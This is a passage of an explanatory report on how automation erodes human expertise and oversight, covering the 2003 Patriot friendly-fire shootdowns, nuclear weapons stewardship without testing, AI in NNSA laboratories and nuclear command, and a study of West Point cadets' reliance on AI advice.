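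Teams are also harder to simulate than individuals. The review team found that the Navy's ship-handling simulators did not adequately train bridge crews together with the sailors in the combat information centre, who track nearby ships. All four accidents involved failures in both places.

Students have spent more hours in simulators since 2017, according to All Hands, the Navy's magazine. GAO's *Navy Readiness*, a report by the congressional watchdog, recommended that the Navy also test officers' ship-driving skill routinely, set standard criteria for qualifying them and regularly ask officers across the fleet about the quality of their training. The Navy agreed. Without such tests, a force that cut junior posts because its simulators had improved might not learn whether the simulators were good enough until the students reached senior posts.

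## What happened when Patriot crews supervised an automated missile system?

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system used software to classify targets while soldiers supervised. In March 2003, a Patriot crew that had met the Army's training standard shot down a British aircraft over Kuwait. Eleven days later, Patriot batteries shot down an American jet. Investigators found that several faults contributed to each shooting. One was limited expertise, which explains the second shooting better than the first.

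### How Patriot engages a target

A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Three soldiers work in the control station: an officer, an assistant and a communications operator. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

The crew cannot see the target. The radar detects an object, and the software uses the object's flight path and other features to classify it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. If no answer comes, the object looks more like an enemy.

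The crew is supposed to supply information the computer lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, which weapons the enemy has and what the rules of engagement allow. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, which was built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much busier skies, where mistaken identity is more likely, so the Army told crews not to use automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984.

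In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Hawley argues that the Army came out of the war overconfident in the system's automatic mode. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's finding that the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names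 the two airmen killed as Kevin Main and David Williams.

Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered models from around the world and were broad enough that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.

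The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be counted from different moments, but either would have left the crew little time to check the machine's classification over a poor radio link. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

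### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News, citing US Central Command, reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, and that no American was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising the system at the time.

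### The F/A-18

UPI (2003) reports that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, listed American Patriot missiles among his top concerns in his last e-mail home. A Patriot killed him on 2 April as he flew back to his aircraft carrier.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they told batteries to keep the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley's 2017 paper, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later blamed on radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

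The interceptor was a PAC-3, which carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. Hawley believes the seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up White's jet instead. He also believes the crew did not know for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Central Command's investigators instead concluded that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not specify which procedures. Hawley's own 2007 report also describes the jet as misclassified, so it remains unclear whether the track came from the aircraft or from interference alone.

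An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the official investigations found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or casualties.

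Its task force identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units also shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged.

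Hawley's 2007 report lists only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, and two of those were against friendly aircraft. Those two errors are a tiny fraction of the times Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft, which the task force estimated to be in the millions, with about 60 units deployed. A crew could therefore watch the system classify objects correctly for weeks, even though nearly one in five of its engagements was wrong. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show how watching a system work well in routine operation can give people too much confidence in its rare, lethal decisions.

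The British board listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, including the aircraft's faulty IFF, its route and the Patriot crew's training. The Register (2004) quotes a description of the soldiers as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The Ministry of Defence's summary instead describes them as fully trained, but criticises their training for teaching them to react quickly and trust Patriot. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had.

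### Hawley's explanation

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to an Army Research Laboratory project in which Hawley's team read the investigation files, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

The team concluded that the Army had automated Patriot without working out what people would still have to do, or whether they could do it. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard".

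Drills work well for setting up a launcher because the steps hardly vary, but an air battle requires people to notice when the usual steps do not fit. Hawley argues that crews who performed their drills well believed they were ready for combat, and their commanders believed it too because the evaluations tested the same drills.

Crews also had little time to become experts. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long people took to qualify for four similar jobs:

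| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months |

The American Patriot figures are minimums based on conversations with experts, and the longer periods include on-the-job experience as well as courses. More than half of the American assistants' initial course covered maintenance. Israeli officers first served as enlisted operators, and an operator who failed a periodic exam came off alert duty automatically. The comparison covers only preparation, and would be more persuasive if it showed that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes.

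The Army's personnel practices made the problem worse because it tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion posts, then move them on before they became proficient. Hawley and colleagues also discuss Bainbridge's point that automation can make a job harder to learn. A beginner on a manual system can handle simple cases before difficult ones, but an automated system may do nearly everything until it fails.

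The problem was mostly that the soldiers had hardly learned to fight an air battle by hand, so few of them can have forgotten how. The Army's decision to use less experienced crews after 1991 suggests how this can happen elsewhere, since long training looks wasteful after a machine performs well in one war.

Hawley had warned about automatic mode before the shootings. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the human side of automated air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later told him it had "predicted everything that happened". The paper was unpublished at the time, but he wrote about the subject for the Army in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), nine years before the war.

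### How much can thin expertise explain?

Both shootings had several causes:

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A descending jet met very broad criteria for a missile | The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Identification signals | The aircraft's IFF failed and the battery lacked the second set of codes | Unclear from the published findings |
| Links between units | The battery had only a radio relay to its battalion | An order to prepare caused a launch |
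| Expertise | The crew had little training in false alarms | The tactical director did not know, or forgot, what his order would do |

Giving each cause a percentage would be a mistake, because removing any one of several might have saved the aircraft. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) similarly argues, in discussing the Tornado, that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts and that investigators too often stop when they find an operator to blame. We can still ask what a more expert crew would have done in the same position.

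It is uncertain whether a more expert crew would have spared the Tornado. The British board concluded that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. Even without a reply, an expert crew would have had some grounds to doubt the computer, since the board thought the known Iraqi threat justified much tighter criteria. But they would have had to act on that doubt within a minute, while an apparent missile flew towards them, and waiting could have killed them if the computer was right. Better equipment and communications would have protected the Tornado more reliably than better judgement.

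Expertise matters more in the F/A-18 case. The tactical director made a mistake about how Patriot worked, and someone who knew the system thoroughly should have realised that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire. But Hawley allows that the director may have known this and forgotten it under pressure. Requiring confirmation before launch could have guarded against this mistake by novices and experts alike.

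The evidence consists of two shootdowns and one incident in which an F-16 escaped. It supports the claim that crews had too little expertise to correct the system's errors. But there was no comparison group of better-trained crews facing the same false tracks, so the evidence cannot show how many such errors an experienced crew would catch.

The shootings also show that training cannot remove every limit on people's ability to check an automated system. A planner can recalculate a tanker's fuel by hand, but a Patriot crew learns what is in the sky mostly through the radar and software it is supposed to check. To contradict the system, the crew needs information from another source. Analysts who see only the images that software selects have the same problem.

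### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, made the first change after White's death. It barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Waiting for permission would often have taken too long against ballistic missiles, but Iraq fired no more that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

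The Army then added more oversight to firing decisions. It put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong.

The Army revised the software and added a coordination centre at battalion headquarters, so that firing decisions would no longer depend on two people in a van. A test in 2006 gave reason to doubt that these changes were enough. According to Hawley, the test unit completed its scheduled training but missed its performance objectives, and friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Because the crews were poorly prepared and the software was new, the test could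 not show how much each contributed to the poor results, but better software had clearly not made up for weak training.

Eleven years later, Hawley wrote that training was still not substantially longer and that soldiers still left hands-on posts too soon. Similar errors still appeared in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He supported keeping automatic mode because people could not keep up with a large missile attack, but he thought the Army still had much to do to prepare people to supervise it.

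Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for the Army and found that training still dealt mainly with procedures (*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, 2019). The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the eight trainers. When the soldiers ranked eight possible problems by the harm they could do to a mission, they put an incomplete understanding of the system first.

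They ranked automation bias second from last. Most said their training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply accept the machine's firing recommendation. The technical specialists worried about it more, and highly experienced soldiers said people could still rely on Patriot too much in other ways. This suggests that seeing the danger takes expertise, although the groups were small and the interviews recorded opinions rather than errors.

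Soldiers also said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about Patriot, particularly on deployments, when they had time with the equipment. Operators in theatre typically work shifts of 12 to 24 hours, which are hard to practise at home.

### Patriot crews in 2025 and 2026

The conflicts in Ukraine and the Middle East were already straining Patriot units in 2023, according to Judson's *Ukraine, Mideast conflicts place renewed pressure on Patriot units*. The strain is now much greater. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes the current fighting as the largest air and missile defence battle in American history. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Working To Better Protect Its Air Defenses* reports that air-defence soldiers in the Middle East have themselves come under attack.

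Oliverio (2026) reports in *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* that the United States has used about two-thirds of its pre-war stock of Patriot interceptors in the war with Iran. A mistaken launch now wastes a scarce missile as well as endangering a friendly aircraft, so careful checking before launch matters more than it did in 2003.

Combat has probably given many crews the console time that Hawley thought they lacked. But crews who mostly face real missiles may learn mainly to trust the computer, as the Army did in 1991. They would also need practice with false tracks and failures of IFF (identification friend or foe), and constantly deployed units have less time for it.

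The Army also planned to merge air and missile defence roles into one new specialty on 1 October 2026 and hoped to recruit about 300 soldiers before then (Terrill, 2026, *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS*). A single specialty could keep experienced soldiers in air defence for longer, but it could also make them divide their practice among more equipment. To address Hawley's main complaint, the Army would have to keep soldiers at the console long enough to become good at the job.

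## Can nuclear weapons expertise survive without practice?

Patriot crews can still fire practice missiles on a range, but American nuclear weapon designers have no equivalent. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, when Congress halted underground tests. Computer simulation now provides much of the information that tests once did. The designers kept working on the same weapons, much like an officer who reviews plans every day but no longer makes them. The weapons laboratories still have able staff 34 years later, but without tests nobody can measure their judgement as directly. The clearest losses of expertise came in factories and military units, where people stopped doing some of the work altogether.

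### Why someone has to judge a simulation

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for American warheads. Its contractors run three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and several factories. The Stockpile Stewardship Program, which began in 1993, is meant to keep old warheads working without nuclear tests.

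A simulation predicts a weapon's behaviour from equations and measured data. Where physicists don't know a quantity well enough, they can choose a value that makes the calculation agree with past tests. This works as long as the weapon stays close to the ones they tested. But parts age, and factories replace them with parts made in new ways. The simulation will still produce a result for the altered weapon, but the result doesn't show whether the old tests support it, so someone has to decide whether to trust it.

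The Defense Science Board (2008), in its study of nuclear deterrence skills, calls testing the final arbiter of whether a design worked, because a failure at the Nevada Test Site would be "painfully obvious". When the United States tested nuclear weapons, designers had to commit to a prediction and then found out whether they were right. Scientists can still compare new simulations with the records of those tests, but someone who already knows the result can adjust a simulation until it matches, and so learns less about how wrong a confident prediction can be.

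In 2008, fewer than two dozen designers remained who had taken part in a nuclear test. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test is now 64, so very few can still be working.

The Board thought the end of testing had received too much attention, however, because relatively few technical staff had ever taken part in a test. Most learned from what the Board calls the other "reality check", the continuous cycle of designing, making and inspecting new weapons. Factories tested components as they produced them, so engineers regularly found out about their mistakes. That cycle stopped around the same time as testing, and its loss affected far more people.

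### Can a nuclear weapon be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, as does Ide's model of novices and mentors. They define it as knowledge that documents and computer files alone cannot effectively pass on, so people mainly learn it by working together (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

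According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the history of how nuclear weapons spread and the recollections of their designers suggest that tacit knowledge is crucial to the work. If design stops and no new generation learns from the old one, that knowledge disappears even though the physics textbooks remain. A country that wanted the weapons again would have to partly reinvent them rather than simply copy them.

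In an article for The Independent, the two researchers give the example of Los Alamos during the Second World War. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller to stay away from the laboratory because he expected the design work to be too simple to be worth Teller's time. The project eventually took thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

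A second inventor has many advantages over the first, who lacked proof that the weapon would work, records of how others had built it and today's much faster computers. MacKenzie and Spinardi allow for this when they say that the weapons would be uninvented only in a "qualified" sense. How much tacit knowledge matters is also disputed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis asks how essential it is to a country that wants nuclear weapons.

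Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, adds that people's views on whether this expertise can survive without practice tend to follow their interests. Laboratories that want money for new designs have reason to stress how perishable their skills are, while critics of new weapons have reason to call those skills recoverable. But the claim that skills fade without practice is also useful to supporters of disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

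Oversight could suffer long before a country forgot how to build a bomb. Engineers might still be able to make every component from the drawings but be unable to tell whether a small change to a component matters.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. When NNSA began to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it had to make more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency no longer knew how. It had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The old production facilities were gone except for a small pilot plant.

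NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan. It would build a new facility early enough to allow two years of trial production, use the pilot plant to experiment in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case this failed. But the new facility opened about a year late, and NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons. It also put off the substitute until 2007, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. A review of an earlier refurbishment had warned NNSA not to assume that "we did it before so we can do it again".

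In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort across the laboratories and factories failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, including $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby, where technicians had to maintain their skills while they waited.

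In 2000, Los Alamos's models were not good enough to show conclusively that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. The Navy also preferred Fogbank because it had been through nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough to give the laboratory more confidence, but people still had to judge when simulation was good enough to rely on in place of a test.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal that traced the Fogbank production problem to an impurity the original makers had depended on without knowing it. Neither better records nor the retired workers would have explained the problem, so a factory that had stayed open might have avoided it only by continuing to do everything the same way. Fogbank is therefore only partly a case of lost tacit knowledge, since no one ever knew some of what the old factory got right.

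People disagreed at the time about what the delay proved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found terrible mismanagement, not a lack of technical expertise. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009), also thought NNSA had managed production badly and said the concerns had since been resolved. Nuclear Watch New Mexico argued that the recovery showed NNSA only had to give the work some priority. But in answers about Fogbank that the Center published, NNSA said it had lost many experienced people to retirement, which made the job harder. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

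Both explanations are probably right. The critics can point out that the new facility and the warhead were each a year late, so better management might have prevented the delay. But NNSA needed a new facility and two years of trials because it had closed the old one and lost the people who ran it.

Recovery also depended on having time. The Navy could replace ageing parts in its existing warheads while it waited until April 2009 for the new ones, but a wartime headquarters that lost its targeting software could not wait a year for its staff to learn to work without it.

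### An officer who could not check the tests

The same GAO report describes a failure of oversight in the refurbishment of the B61 bomb. The Air Force's lead project officer was supposed to review NNSA's design and testing. According to Air Force officials, he lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so, and did not alert the service to significant concerns about the tests.

The Air Force did not object to the missing tests until NNSA had finished most of the others and was preparing for full production. It then demanded more tests, but NNSA planned to complete them only after the refurbished bombs had returned to the stockpile. The project officer had a formal role in checking the work but could not carry out that role, and nobody else in the organisation noticed the problem in time.

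Slow communication also caused problems. NNSA spent time testing the bomb under conditions that the armed forces no longer used, because US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, took years to tell NNSA about the change and revise the requirement. A more knowledgeable project officer might have caught this, but so might a routine review of the requirements.

### Designers, planners and operators in 2008

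The Defense Science Board's study covered everyone involved in nuclear deterrence, from scientists to missile crews. It found that the contractor workforce in the weapons programme shrank from 51,000 in 1992 to about 25,000 in 2000 and 20,000 in 2007. The workforce was also aging. In 1999 a commission found that 34 percent of employees with critical skills were over 50, and by 2008 the share was 40 percent in the laboratories and more than 45 percent in the factories.

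About 12,800 of the 20,000 workers had skills that the programme considered essential. Some 4,000 of them were already eligible to retire, and the laboratories and factories expected that number to reach 7,000 by 2012. Most of those eligible stayed on, which kept their experience in the workforce but hid how few successors they had. From 2005 to 2007, nearly 1,000 people left each year and only about 600 joined.

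Most of this decline followed from the end of the Cold War. A smaller arsenal needs fewer people, so the fall from 51,000 to 20,000 does not by itself show a loss of verification capacity. The age figures are more worrying, because they suggest that the programme had kept its experts without training enough successors.

Planning and operations also lacked staff, skills and practice. Strategic Command's bomber task force had 49 people in 1994. It later absorbed another task force and was supposed to gain 12 posts, but received only one. By the time of the study it was down to 26 people, was short-handed and lacked essential skills. Bomber units had last practised nuclear alert in September 1992. Exercises since then had ended soon after crews prepared their aircraft, so nobody could tell whether the crews could stay ready for days or weeks.

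The wing that provided technical support for all the land-based missiles had about 350 people, but none of its active-duty members had ever operated a missile. Submarine missile technicians' training became shorter and more computer-based around the same time that their work changed. They told the task force that "nobody really fixes anything" because they replaced whole components, and their knowledge of the system declined as a result. This resembles deskilling by automation, since the technicians kept the weapons working but no longer did the repairs that had taught them how the weapons worked.

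Image analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had less than a year's experience on average before AI accelerated the agency's targeting work, so a shortage of experienced people there today would not necessarily be the result of AI.

The Board described most operators as well trained and properly examined, and it thought the expertise of those still working on nuclear weapons was generally high. But it relied mainly on briefings, site visits and a survey, and did not test whether people could find planted errors. Contractors also told the Board that only new programmes would preserve their skills. They may have been right, but they wanted those programmes and so had an interest in saying this.

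Other evidence supports the concern about the Air Force. In 2006 it sent missile components to Taiwan by mistake, and in 2007 a crew flew nuclear weapons across the country without knowing they were on board. According to the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which the Secretary of Defense appointed in 2008, investigations of these incidents found that expertise, focus and discipline had seriously eroded. Basic checks should have caught both errors, so they are stronger evidence of poor discipline than of an inability to solve hard problems. In 2009 the Air Force put its nuclear bombers and missiles under a new command, so the Board's findings may no longer apply to its units.

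An earlier forecast by the Board is also hard to assess. FAS's *US Strategic Strike Skills Are Fading, DSB Warns* (2006) reports that the Board thought a serious loss of critical skills was possible within a decade, particularly in ballistic missiles, and that engineers might be unable to deal with unanticipated failures. The Minuteman III missiles it was worried about are still in service 20 years later. This is encouraging, but a skill needed only for unexpected failures could disappear unnoticed until one occurred.

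### Experiments, mentors and rival teams

The stewardship programme tried to give designers other ways to discover their mistakes. Scientists test materials and components in experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, then compare the results with their simulations. Some of the equipment is old, and in September 2026 NNSA (2026) approved the next stage in renewing a 50-year-old accelerator at Los Alamos that it uses to sustain the stockpile. The experiments provide real feedback, but each covers only part of what happens in a weapon, so someone still has to judge what the results imply for the whole weapon.

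Universities do not teach the specific science of nuclear weapons, so the laboratories have to train and mentor recruits themselves. Since the end of the Cold War, NNSA and its contractors have paid for internships, courses and programmes to retain knowledge. The Defense Science Board found it difficult to tell whether these worked.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves and passes on knowledge, including changes to weapons training. Its website describes an archive that collects and explains old data, and reports that more than 100 employees have completed a master's degree in engineering technology at Texas A&M University. The laboratory is clearly taking the problem seriously, but the number of degrees does not measure judgement.

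Designers also need new problems, because maintaining a weapon means inheriting choices that others made decades ago about how to balance one risk against another. In the 2000s the laboratories worked on the proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead partly to exercise design skills, but Congress did not approve full engineering development. The Board recommended that designers keep exploring new weapons and building prototypes, without a commitment to produce them. This would provide practice, but critics could reasonably fear that a prototype would create pressure to produce the weapon.

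Rival teams can also assess the same weapon independently, as the laboratories did with the W76. The Board recommended this for future refurbishments, both to find faults and to improve the staff's expertise. A rival team has a reason to look for errors and no reason to defend the original design. But both teams depend on the same old tests and neither can carry out a new one, so both could reach the same wrong conclusion.

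Related civilian work can preserve some skills as well. The aircraft industry was confident it could still design a nuclear bomber because it had never stopped designing aircraft. The Board agreed, except for two specifically nuclear skills: protecting the aircraft from nuclear effects and meeting the special safety and security requirements. For missiles, the Navy proposed to keep making 12 rocket motors a year to preserve production skills.

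The cost of all this is hard to determine. NNSA estimated that it spent $2.1 billion refurbishing weapons from 2003 to 2008, according to GAO, but this paid for finished weapons as well as practice. The Board calls a full range of "real and engaging work" the only validated way to sustain unique skills. That is plausible, but the Board did not compare groups that kept their skills in different ways.

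The Board thought the laboratories had done an outstanding job of developing simulations to compensate for the loss of testing. It could not assess whether the country could still take a new weapon from design to production, because nobody had done so for more than 15 years. The armed forces continue to rely on the warheads without new tests, but this reflects the experts' confidence and so is not independent evidence that the confidence is justified.

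### Fewer federal overseers in 2026

The latest figures come from GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026. NNSA's federal staff, who oversee the contractors, peaked at 1,991 around the end of 2024. By March 2026 the agency had lost 236 of them, or 11.9 percent, including nuclear engineers and contract specialists.

| Group | Earlier number | Later number |
|---|---|---|
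| Contractor staff in the weapons programme | 51,000 (1992) | About 20,000 (2007) |
| Essential contractor staff able to retire | About 4,000 (2007) | About 7,000 (2012, projected) |
| Strategic Command's bomber task force | 49 (1994) | 26 (2008 study) |
| NNSA federal staff | 1,991 (around the end of 2024) | 1,755 (March 2026) |

NNSA now has about 70,000 contractor staff, including people who work on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The 2007 figure was less than a third as large, but it left those people out, so the two are not directly comparable. If the contractor workforce stayed near 70,000 while the federal staff shrank, the number of contractors per federal employee rose from about 35 to 40.

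The cuts came while the workload was at its highest since the Cold War, with a $200 billion effort to modernise weapons and facilities over two decades. NNSA had begun to rebuild its federal workforce in 2024, but stopped workforce planning and limited hiring in response to presidential directives in early 2025. Most of those who left chose to retire or resign. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the agency has reduced its oversight of nuclear material security as a result. *GAO Urges NNSA to Assess Workforce Needs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO had already asked NNSA in July for a full analysis of the staff it needs.

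Automation did not cause these losses, but they affect who is available to check automated work.

### AI in the laboratories

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, says in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the resulting platform will help improve warhead designs, discover materials and speed up production. He also says that the laboratories have used a commercial frontier model on classified computers with no outside connection. Bennet (2026) reports in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* that two more supercomputers are on the way.

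The first demonstration was Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The laboratories designed it with AI and 3D-printed it. According to NNSA (2026), developing it this way was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. In May 2026 scientists dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful flight tests.

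Aires Tide is good evidence that AI can speed up this kind of engineering, because the scientists could fly the result. They cannot test a whole warhead in the same way. If AI proposed a change to one, engineers could test the separate parts, but people would have to judge from simulations how the whole weapon would perform. Most of those people have never seen a nuclear test contradict a simulation. If they also hand over to AI much of the work of setting up and questioning simulations, they could lose some of the practice that replaced testing.

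AI might improve weapons designers' judgement rather than weaken it. It could search decades of test records for results that don't fit a simulation, or challenge a young designer's assumptions more often than a busy mentor could. Which effect is larger will depend on whether designers still form their own view before consulting the AI.

Williams says that AI can support human expertise but never replace it, and NNSA promises to keep human judgement "firmly at the center". These commitments cover the role people will have, but not how a designer who works with AI every day will remain able to find its mistakes.

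### AI in nuclear command

Much less public information is available about AI in nuclear command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) says that countries have begun adding AI to nuclear systems without the necessary safety and security frameworks. It calls on every nuclear-armed country to conduct new fail-safe reviews that account for AI.

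Williams says that only the President can decide to use American nuclear weapons. But a president would depend on warnings and options that others had prepared, perhaps with AI, and would have very little time to question them. Someone earlier in the process would have to recognise a false warning, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

The Defense Science Board found weaknesses among the people who would do this work. Strategic Command had given up the posts it needed for nuclear reconnaissance planning and no longer had a dedicated team to assess damage. Senior leaders did not routinely take part in war games involving nuclear forces. In some exercises where an adversary used a nuclear weapon, controllers had to start again because the decision-makers did not know what to do. Those findings are 18 years old, and there seems to be no comparable public data on today's planners.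 If the gaps remain, the shortage of expertise would make an AI planning tool attractive but also make its work hard to check.

The Institute for Security and Technology runs a programme that gives mid-career professionals who work on nuclear policy practical technical knowledge of AI. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a week that the first participants spent in the San Francisco Bay Area, and argues that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's fields. Participants would still need nuclear expertise to recognise when an AI system gives a wrong answer.

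No public study seems to have tested whether the people who check AI in nuclear laboratories or headquarters can find its errors unaided. The laboratories could test this better than most organisations because they have the records of more than a thousand nuclear tests. They could give the details of an old test to designers who have not studied it, ask them to predict the result without AI, and compare their predictions with the recorded result.

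## Do people with less expertise check AI output less well?

Lost expertise weakens oversight only if people who know less about a subject also catch fewer of a machine's errors. That seems likely, though a weapon designer who can predict an old test result unaided might still accept an AI's wrong prediction about a new design. Researchers have hardly tested the question. They have mostly compared soldiers with civilians, or people who know more about AI with those who know less, and counted how often each group takes a machine's advice. In the most relevant military experiment, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. Older research found that experts follow bad advice too.

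### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The cadets were surveyed in May 2025 while taking a compulsory course in international relations, and about 45 percent of those invited completed the survey. The civilians came from an earlier survey in nine countries, and all of them had attended university and were 25 or younger.

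Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then got a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

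| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

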